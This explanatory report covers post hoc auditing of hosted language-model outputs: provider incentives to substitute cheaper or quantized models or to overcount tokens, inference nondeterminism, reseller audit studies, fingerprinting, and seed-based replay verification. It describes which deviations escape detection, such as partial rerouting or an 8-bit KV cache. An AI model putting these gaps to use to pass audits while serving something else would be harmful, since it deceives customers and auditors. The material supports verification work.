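# Incentives for honest inference when every output of a hosted AI model can be audited afterwards

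## What does a customer of a hosted model pay for, and what can it not see?

A hosted AI model is a large language model that a company runs on its own servers and sells access to. The customer sends text, gets text back, and pays for the amount of both. Most businesses buy access this way because they do not own the hardware that the largest models need. The customer never sees the model, so a company that advertises an expensive model can run a cheaper one, and the answers may look much the same.

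In a post hoc audit, an auditor picks an answer that the company has already served and tests whether the promised model, with the promised settings, could have produced it. If the company cannot predict which answers the auditor will pick, cheating on any of them carries some risk of being caught. The hope is that this risk makes honesty more profitable than cheating, even when the auditor checks only a small share of the traffic.

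### From prompt to bill

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who asks "What is the oldest city in the world?" and gets the answer "Damascus". The customer sends the question to the provider, the company that runs the model, through an API. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The provider puts the question into the model's prompt format, which marks where the user's words begin and end, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*, and English text averages about four characters per token.

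The model then makes one pass of arithmetic over these tokens (a forward pass) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. How the server chooses among them depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. At temperature zero the server always takes the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding. Above zero it draws at random, with better odds for higher scores. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most serving software makes the draw. It adds a random number to each logit and takes the largest sum:

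$$t = \arg\max_i \, (\ell_i + T \cdot g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the pseudorandom number. A generator computes the numbers $g_i$ from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. Anyone who knows the exact logits, the settings and the seed can therefore work out which token the server had to pick.

The server appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating this until the answer ends. It stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

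The provider bills the customer for the number of tokens multiplied by a price. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for gpt-6-astra, its most expensive flagship model, on prompts of ordinary length. A request with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out cost 3.5 cents. The same request to gpt-6-luna, the cheapest model in the family, cost a hundredth of that. The customer learns the token count from the API's response, where the provider fills it in.

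### Who sees what

The lab is the organisation that trained the model. Sometimes the lab is also the provider, as when OpenAI sells access to its own closed-weight models, which are models whose weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) are kept secret. Other labs, such as DeepSeek, publish their weights, so any company with enough hardware can become a provider.

Resellers such as OpenRouter pass a customer's request on to another company's servers. In November 2026, OpenRouter's page for one open-weight model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, listed 17 providers with output prices from about $0.75 to $5.94 per million tokens. With prices this varied, a customer can't infer from the price what is running. The spread isn't evidence of cheating, because the lowest price reflected an 81% discount and the highest bought extra speed.

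The provider can see the model's weights, the precision of the arithmetic, the logits, the seed and how busy the servers are. The reseller sees only the request, the answer and whatever the provider declares about itself. OpenRouter lets its customers filter providers by numerical precision, and the labels in its *Provider Routing* run from 4-bit to 32-bit formats and include "unknown".

The customer sees the text and the token count. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no log probabilities, while others returned them for anything from one token to the top twenty candidates at each position. The provider also supplies these numbers, so they help only as far as someone can check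 them.

A lab that publishes its weights cannot see inside other companies' servers either. The auditor sees what the other parties give it and, for an open-weight model, has its own copy of the weights.

### Why cheating can pay

Economists call this situation moral hazard: one party can take actions that affect the other and that the other cannot observe. In the usual model a principal (the customer) delegates a task to an agent (the provider). Artola Velasco and colleagues note that hosted models depart from the textbook in one respect. In the textbook the principal designs the contract, so as to give the agent a reason to behave, whereas here the provider sets the price and the customer takes it or leaves it. They write the provider's gain from one request as

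$$U = r(\tilde{t}) - c_{\text{gen}}(t) - c_{\pi}(t)$$

where $t$ is the sequence of tokens the model really generated, $\tilde{t}$ is the sequence the provider reports, $r$ is the price, $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating the answer, and $c_{\pi}$ is the cost of working out a false report (zero for an honest provider). A provider can raise $U$ by generating the answer more cheaply or by reporting more tokens.

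The simplest way for a provider to save money is to run a smaller model than the one it sells. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B but serves the 70-billion-parameter version. Karvonen and colleagues regard the forward pass as the main source of the economic incentive to degrade the service, because it takes up nearly all of the computation in serving a request.

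A subtler change is to lower the model's precision through quantization, which means storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and the loss in quality can be very small. NVIDIA (2026) published an openly labelled 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and compared it with the original on six benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored 88.42 against 88.51 on graduate-level science questions and 50.69 against 51.39 on difficult tasks in a computer terminal, and it scored slightly higher than the original on three of the six. Most of these were single runs, so the differences could be due to chance. The original also already stores much of its weight data in 4 bits, so this is a smaller reduction than going from 16 bits to 4. Still, a customer who received the NVIDIA version under the original's name would be unlikely to notice from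 the answers. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing.

A provider could also overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model generated. In the Damascus example, the model generated two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same text. The customer has no record of the generation to check the report against.

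Paying for results instead of tokens would change these incentives. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) takes this approach but notes that evaluations are noisy, so a provider might pay to run the good model and still score poorly, and that risk is a reason to underinvest. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats both the choice of model and the number of tokens it can use on a problem as hidden from the customer, and derives a payment rule that covers both. Such contracts tie payment to the customer's outcome without revealing what ran on the server, which an audit is meant to check directly.

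Deviations can happen without fraud. Cai and colleagues mention providers that reroute requests to another version of a model when servers are overloaded, and software bugs can degrade answers by accident.

### The specification

An audit tests an output against a specification, which is everything the provider promises about a request: the weights, the numerical precision, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the seed. An advertised model name is much less specific.

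vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its setup guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lists four sets of files under that name. A provider could serve the preview release today and truthfully call it DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though the official release of August 2026, numbered 0813, scored much higher. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, the preview scored 72.1 and the official release scored 87.9. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, they scored 12.8 and 62.7.

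| Part of the specification | What the name "DeepSeek V4 Pro" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Weights | The preview, the August release, NVIDIA's 4-bit version, or the preview with a module that speeds up generation |
| Numerical precision | DeepSeek's own mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights or NVIDIA's conversion; the precision of the KV cache |
| Prompt format | The August release has its own encoding code in place of the usual template; one of three levels of reasoning effort |
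| Sampling settings | DeepSeek recommends temperature 1.0, with a top-p of 1.0 or, for agents, 0.95 (top-p sets how many unlikely tokens the server discards before the draw) |
| Seed | Any number |

Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's price list includes aliases such as gpt-daybreak-blue-latest, which pointed to gpt-5.6-sol in September 2026. OpenAI says it will point the alias to newer models as they come out. This isn't dishonest, but a customer who wants to audit an answer later needs to know which model the alias pointed to on the day the answer was generated.

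### Why the same request gives different text

A customer with a full specification can seldom check a hosted model's output by running the request again on a trusted copy and comparing the text. This is true even at temperature zero, where nothing is drawn at random.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A forward pass contains an enormous number of sums, and graphics processors (GPUs) split each one into parts that they compute in parallel.

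*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that identical requests get slightly different logits mainly because the batch size varies. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the software splits the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The last digits of a customer's logits therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The long-standing explanation was that the parts of a sum finish in an unpredictable order. The post argues that this is mostly wrong, because a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets the same result to the last bit every time.

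Usually this doesn't change the text, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run then continues from a different token, so the two answers can become very different.

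Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and asked for 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to software that splits the sums the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the better of two deterministic versions.

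That fix works for a given type of machine with given software, and providers use many types. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. At the common 16-bit precision BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of roughly 9,000 tokens, so an honest provider's bill can also vary a great deal. Using 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the differences, but it is slower and takes more memory.

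Outputs can vary even with a fixed seed, because the seed fixes the random numbers $g_i$ but not the logits $\ell_i$. OpenAI's guide offers customers who set a seed only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and Microsoft's *reproducible output* offers a "best effort". Both companies return a fingerprint that changes when they alter their systems. Customers may lose even this limited control, as a user on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has marked the parameter as deprecated in its main chat interface. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) observes that many people still assume greedy decoding is repeatable in benchmark tests and automated grading.

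### Two hypotheses and two errors

A mismatch between the served text and a rerun therefore proves nothing by itself. The auditor has to decide whether the mismatch is of the kind and size that rounding produces. Karvonen and colleagues put this as a choice between two hypotheses:

- $H_0$: the provider followed the specification, and any discrepancy is numerical noise.
- $H_1$: the provider deviated from it, for example with other weights, a lower precision or a different temperature.

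The auditor computes a score $S$ that measures how far a batch of outputs is from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, and flags the batch if $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To set the threshold, the auditor first scores outputs it knows were produced honestly, ideally on several types of hardware, and sees how large the scores get.

A false positive is an honest output or provider that the auditor wrongly flags. A false negative is a deviation that the auditor misses, and the detection probability is the chance that the auditor catches it. A higher threshold for flagging produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Karvonen and colleagues evaluate their methods at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, an auditor who tested an honest provider once a day would wrongly flag it three or four times a year, and the provider would be fined each time if every flag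 led to a fine.

In Cai and colleagues' version of the test, $H_0$ is that the provider's answers follow the same probability distribution as the promised model's, over all the prompts a customer might send. This suits a customer who can only send queries and collect text, but it describes the service as a whole. The version in *DiFR* covers particular outputs and includes the seed among the promises, which gives a provider much less freedom to deviate from what it promised.

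Neither version depends on motive, so a bug and a fraud both count as $H_1$. The line between noise and deviation is also partly a matter of choice. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at the same nominal settings in two serving programs, and the difference between the programs was about as large as the effect of cutting the KV cache to 8 bits. They decided this was too much to count as noise and left the second program out of their honest baseline. A provider that used the second program in good faith could therefore fail the audit, unless the specification had listed the acceptable software beforehand.

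## How often do hosted models differ from what is advertised?

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups of researchers bought access to hosted models as ordinary customers and compared the answers with those from a source they trusted. They found differences in about 30% to 45% of the cases they tested. This is not an estimate of how many providers cheat, because a difference can have causes other than a cheaper model and nobody tested a random sample of the market.

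Tests run without logs or seeds are cruder than checking individual outputs against a full specification, but they are the main evidence about what providers and resellers do in practice.

### Llama models in the summer of 2024

The earliest of these audits, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), tested four versions of Meta's open-weight Llama model in the summer of 2024. It covered 31 endpoints at nine providers, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one provider.

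Since Meta publishes the weights, Gao and colleagues could run the real model themselves. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to the endpoint and to their own copy, collected about ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, and measured how far apart the two sets of answers were:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the endpoint to the same prompt, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. The result is large when answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, the expected result is zero. The auditor flags the endpoint only if the result is larger than chance alone would produce.

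Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. The rule was lenient, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models and Amazon Bedrock's for three, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang co-founded Together, but he and his co-authors state that they did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

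Some of the 20 endpoints that passed could easily have been running at 8 bits. In simulations with Llama-3.1 8B, this kind of test caught a 4-bit version every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, when it was set to flag an honest endpoint up to 5% of the time.

A provider could also fail the test while serving the right model. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the samples that Gao and colleagues print mainly show less variety. For a passage about a book of interviews with horror film veterans, all three of Perplexity's continuations gave the same publisher and year, while the trusted copy's continuations differed. A provider that used the right weights but a lower temperature than the customer asked for would produce this pattern.

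### Resellers

An outside auditor has no copy of a closed-weight model, so they have to use the lab's own API as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of resellers that offer models in places where the labs don't sell them, often at a discount. They searched code published with research papers and traced 17 such resellers to 187 papers, 116 of them in peer-reviewed venues. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four resellers had shut down by the time of writing.

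Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from each of three of the more popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, a program that sends specially designed questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest model was not the advertised one. When they tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints.

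Only six of the 11 failures look like a cheaper or weaker model. GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, at two resellers, and DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled its non-reasoning one at two. GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat resembled Gemma-2-9B. Another failure was a different version of DeepSeek-Chat. In the other four, the closest match was larger or newer than the advertised model, for example GPT-5 where the customer had ordered GPT-5-mini. A reseller would probably not save money by serving GPT-5 as GPT-5-mini, so some of these may be errors of the method or harmless routing.

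Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, through Google's API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, but they didn't test this. The resellers' scores were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

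Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial resellers with a different method. They asked 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, five times each, and required the model to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. They then trained classifiers to recognise each model from features such as whether the answer was right and how many steps it took. For the four models in the main comparison, the classifiers attributed 96% to 98% of answers from the official APIs to the right model. At five of the nine resellers that sold GPT-5, they attributed between 89% and 97% of the answers sold as GPT-5 to that model. At the other four, they attributed 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

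They also tested memory by stating a fact early in a 25-turn conversation and asking about it at the end. Through the official API, GPT-4o answered correctly in all five runs. Through one reseller, it did so in one or two. That reseller may have used a weaker model, or it may have silently dropped the older part of the conversation to save tokens. Two of the ten resellers charged more for GPT-4o than their own prices and token counts implied, one of them by 63%.

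In the most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (October 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong, and asked each question five times. They flagged nine resellers, one of which answered 41% of the questions correctly with Claude Opus 5, compared with 100% for Anthropic's own API.

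Seven of the nine were among the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and the other two were among the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more is at best weak protection.

### A different model, a different configuration or an unstable service

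A reseller that fails one of these tests may be running another model, or the right model with different instructions, settings or limits. Or the service may be unstable, so that the customer gets the right model on some requests or days but not on others.

Configuration can change a model's results even when the model itself is the one advertised. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues included an instruction that told the model to refuse explicitly when it didn't know an answer. Claude Opus 5 got 6 of 40 questions right with the instruction and 20 without it. A reseller that puts its own instructions in front of the customer's prompt could change the results just as much. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately overrode settings while keeping the model the same, and for some models even minor changes were enough to fail their test. They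 conclude that an auditor who sees only text can't tell whether the cause of a failure is a substitute model, a hidden prompt or an added tool.

Token counts can provide limited evidence of what resellers do with a request. For one short question to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens, while three of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested reported about 4,400. The surplus was nearly the same at all three, and most of it came from a cache. This is consistent with the resellers adding a long fixed prompt, but they could also have been misreporting the count. Another reseller's surplus was about 59,500 tokens on Claude Opus 5, and its answers mentioned disabled tools, as if the request had passed through a coding assistant.

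A lab can also change the configuration of its own product while still serving the model it names. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the change did not affect the API.

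To see how stable the resellers were, Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. They flagged nine combinations both times, five only the first time, and two only the second time. Most of the lost flags had been small differences near the threshold, and the official APIs' scores also moved by a few points between rounds. But one reseller that charged the official price went from no gap to a gap of 25 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra. In the second round, its model sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Some of the requests were probably reaching an older model.

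### Error without fraud

Bugs can cause instability. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes the best-documented case, in which three separate faults had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks.

- From August 5, the company's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.
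- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so that a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
- Also in late August, an update exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The server sometimes lost track of the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

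Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation at the end of the month and deployed the main fixes between September 2 and 16. Finding and fixing the problem took weeks even though Anthropic had the weights, the servers and the source code. Its benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

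An outside auditor would have found the problem harder to detect. Of 250 test queries in early August, about two would have gone to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up messages. Some customers therefore got much worse service than the average suggests, and an auditor with a separate account might have seen nothing wrong.

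Anthropic writes that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs alone were to blame. The detailed account is believable, but customers had no way to check it. From outside, a request sent to the wrong server by mistake looks the same as one sent there to save money. An audit can show that an output broke the specification, but comparing answers gives no evidence that the provider knew, which fraud also requires. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a reseller sells one model and the fingerprint points to another, but they add that the term doesn't establish what the operator intended.

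### What a fingerprint match is worth

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes the model from others. The cheapest one so far relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models on OpenRouter prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The study used ten such tasks in four languages, and all 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

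Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and two different models 0.46. The same model at two providers was typically 0.23 apart, so the provider makes a difference. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure were 0.39 apart. Bruckner lists updated weights, authorised quantization and caching as innocent explanations.

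The closest match in the study was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as when a model is compared with itself. This is good evidence that the two are related, but fingerprints don't reliably show which model another was built from. A version of Nemotron that NVIDIA built from Llama 3.3 looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model, presumably because NVIDIA's further training had overwritten the original patterns in Llama's output.

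A match can also be wrong because the auditor has to choose from a list of known models. The two resellers whose GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B are probably an example. Their accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on the same contest, it scored 3%. A 9-billion-parameter model of that generation would hardly come close to GPT-5, so GLM-4-9B almost certainly didn't answer those questions. The match was also poor, with a distance of 21 to 24, compared with 13 between the official GPT-5 and its own reference. The fingerprint suggests that the resellers' service differed from the official one, but it doesn't identify the difference. They may have run a strong model that wasn't on the list, GPT-5 behind a long prompt, or different models for different requests.

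Passing a test also doesn't prove that a provider is serving the advertised model. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that secretly sends some GPT-6 Astra requests to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged the reseller in 4% of simulations when it rerouted a quarter of the requests, 78% when it rerouted half, and 100% when it rerouted all of them.

### Why the counts give no rate for the market

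Averaging the failure rates would not give the share of dishonest providers, because of how the researchers found their samples.

| Audit | Failures | How the sample came about |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 11 of 31 endpoints | Nine well-known companies that sold Llama models |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 11 of 24 endpoints | Three resellers, chosen for popularity, access and range of models |
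| Bruckner, 2026 | 10 of 34 pairs of providers | Models that OpenRouter happened to send to more than one provider |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 9 of 20 resellers | Chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches; English interface, small deposit, card or PayPal |

Wu and colleagues also added more resellers after first examining four cheap ones. Even if their 20 resellers had been a random sample, nine failures would be consistent with a true failure rate between about 23% and 68%. The 24 endpoints in the CISPA study belong to only three businesses, each of which probably handles its eight models similarly, so they provide less information than 24 independent sellers would.

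When cheating is rare, errors in the tests can make most of the flags false. If Bruckner sets the threshold so that the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest endpoints and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints ran the wrong model, an auditor would catch about 46 of them but would also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones. These figures assume that the reference comes from the same provider as the endpoint. The test is less accurate with a reference from a different provider, which is the usual situation in an audit.

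These tests also err in the other direction, often missing 8-bit versions and partial substitution. All the counts treat a tiny reseller and a giant provider alike, although customers care about the share of requests that go wrong. To estimate that share, an auditor would need a random sample of real traffic, and only the providers and resellers have the logs to draw it from.

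## How can an output be checked after it was produced?

The audits of 2024 to 2026 sent new questions to a service. They can show that the service differs from the advertised model, but not whether a particular past answer came from that model. To check a past answer, an auditor has to work out what the advertised model would have written. Running the request again isn't enough, because rounding differences can change the output even when the model is the same.

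Karvonen and colleagues check outputs with a method they call Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". The provider and the auditor both know the seed, so the random part of the generation is the same for both and only the logits can differ. That difference is usually tiny if the provider ran the promised model, and larger if it ran a cheaper one.

### Gumbel-Max sampling

The random numbers $g_i$ in the sum $\ell_i + T g_i$, which most serving software uses to pick a token, follow the Gumbel distribution. For each token, the software draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u)$. With noise of this shape, the chance that token $i$ has the largest sum is

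$$P(t = i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / T}}$$

which is exactly the probability that the model gives to that token at temperature $T$. This is the Gumbel-Max trick, and engineers use it because it runs faster on GPUs than the alternatives. The customer gets text with the right probabilities, even though the seed fixes every draw.

Before drawing a token, the software usually removes unlikely ones. Top-k keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. The auditor has to apply the same filters.

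### Replaying a logged answer

The auditor joins the logged prompt and answer into one text and runs a trusted copy of the model over it in a single forward pass, which gives the logits at every position in the answer. This takes less computing time than generating the answer did, because the provider had to run the model once for each new token, while the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 5 times.

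The single pass also stops small errors from piling up. The auditor computes each position in the replay from the words the provider served, so a changed word counts only once. In an ordinary rerun, one changed word can change the rest of the answer.

At each position, the auditor regenerates the noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logits and finds the token with the largest sum, $\hat{t}$. The token that the provider served is $t^*$. The score for the position is the difference between their sums:

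$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise it is positive and grows as the served token becomes harder to explain. The score is infinite if the filters should have removed the served token. The auditor therefore caps all scores at a maximum, $\Delta_{\max}$, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the result.

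A single position rarely proves anything, so the auditor averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold. The auditor makes a small change to its own copy of the model, such as storing the KV cache in 8 bits, and tolerates any provider that scores no worse than the changed copy.

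### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C. At some position their logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the noise values 0.3, 1.1 and −0.2. Adding the noise to the logits gives 2.3, 2.6 and −0.2, so an honest server picks B.

Now suppose the provider secretly runs a quantized version, whose logits are slightly off: 2.2, 1.3 and 0.1. With the same noise, the sums are 2.5, 2.4 and −0.1, and the server picks A. The auditor replays the position with the real model and finds that the server should have picked B, whose sum is 2.6 compared with 2.3 for A, so the score is 0.3.

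Without the seed, the auditor would have had no reason to suspect token A, because the real model gives it a probability of 57% and gives B only 35%. A is wrong only because the random draw set by the seed selects a different token.

A score of 0.3 could still come from an honest server, but only with an unusually large rounding error. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size in greedy decoding rarely altered a token, and that the top two logits were close together when it did. If the provider had served C, the score would have been 2.8, which a small rounding error can't explain.

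An audit needs many tokens because the quantized model also often picks the right token. If the noise for B had been 1.6 instead of 1.1, both versions would have chosen B, and the position would have provided no evidence.

### How many tokens an audit needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations on 2,000 prompts, or about a million tokens per configuration. The reference was vLLM on an H200 GPU with 16-bit weights. Four other configurations followed the specification but used different GPUs, split the work across four GPUs, or ran Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The last four broke the specification by using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

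| Provider's configuration | Tokens that match, Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens that match, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (H200, vLLM) | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 99% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The paper reports in summary that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the auditor. This holds for the two smaller models in every honest configuration, but not always for the largest one. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model usually gives one token nearly all the probability, so the random draw rarely changes which token is chosen. The evidence comes from the minority of positions where the probability was spread over several tokens.

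To measure detection, Karvonen and colleagues drew random batches of tokens and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a dishonest batch scores higher than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. This slightly overstates how well detection would work in practice, because it includes thresholds that would flag many honest providers. Counting only thresholds with a false positive rate of up to 1%, the AUC is 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

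An 8-bit KV cache is a smaller change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. It took more on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the AUC at the strict false positive rate was 0.72 with 1,000 tokens, 0.93 with 3,000 and 1.000 with 10,000. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites OpenRouter usage data in which the average response had about 600 tokens. So an auditor might detect 4-bit weights from one or two answers, but would need a batch of answers to detect an 8-bit cache, and the verdict would apply to the whole batch. Detection may also take somewhat more tokens with real answers than it did in the experiments, because neighbouring words in one answer are less independent than words drawn at random from many answers.

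An auditor that had to accept several types of hardware could not detect the smallest changes. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not detect a temperature of 1.1 at the strict rate even with 10,000 tokens, because 99% of the tokens matched at the wrong temperature but only 97% matched when an honest provider used an A100. When the auditor used the same GPU type, software and division of work as the provider, it could detect even this change with a few thousand tokens. A provider that states its hardware in the specification therefore gets a stricter audit, with less risk that the auditor mistakes hardware differences for cheating.

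Hugging Face's software was the second serving program that Karvonen and colleagues left out of their honest baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Excluding infinite scores, its runs averaged 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version in vLLM. After adding the Hugging Face runs to the honest baseline, the auditor could still detect 4-bit weights but had trouble detecting the 8-bit cache. One likely reason the 4-bit weights remained detectable is that the filters should have removed 1.1% of that version's tokens, compared with 0.2% in the Hugging Face runs.

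Averaging is also a poor way to find rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the logits 1% of the time and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score didn't reveal the bug. When they used only the largest 0.01% of scores, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend using several such statistics. That makes sense, but each one adds false positives. Five tests with a false positive rate of 1% each could flag an honest batch up to 5% of the time.

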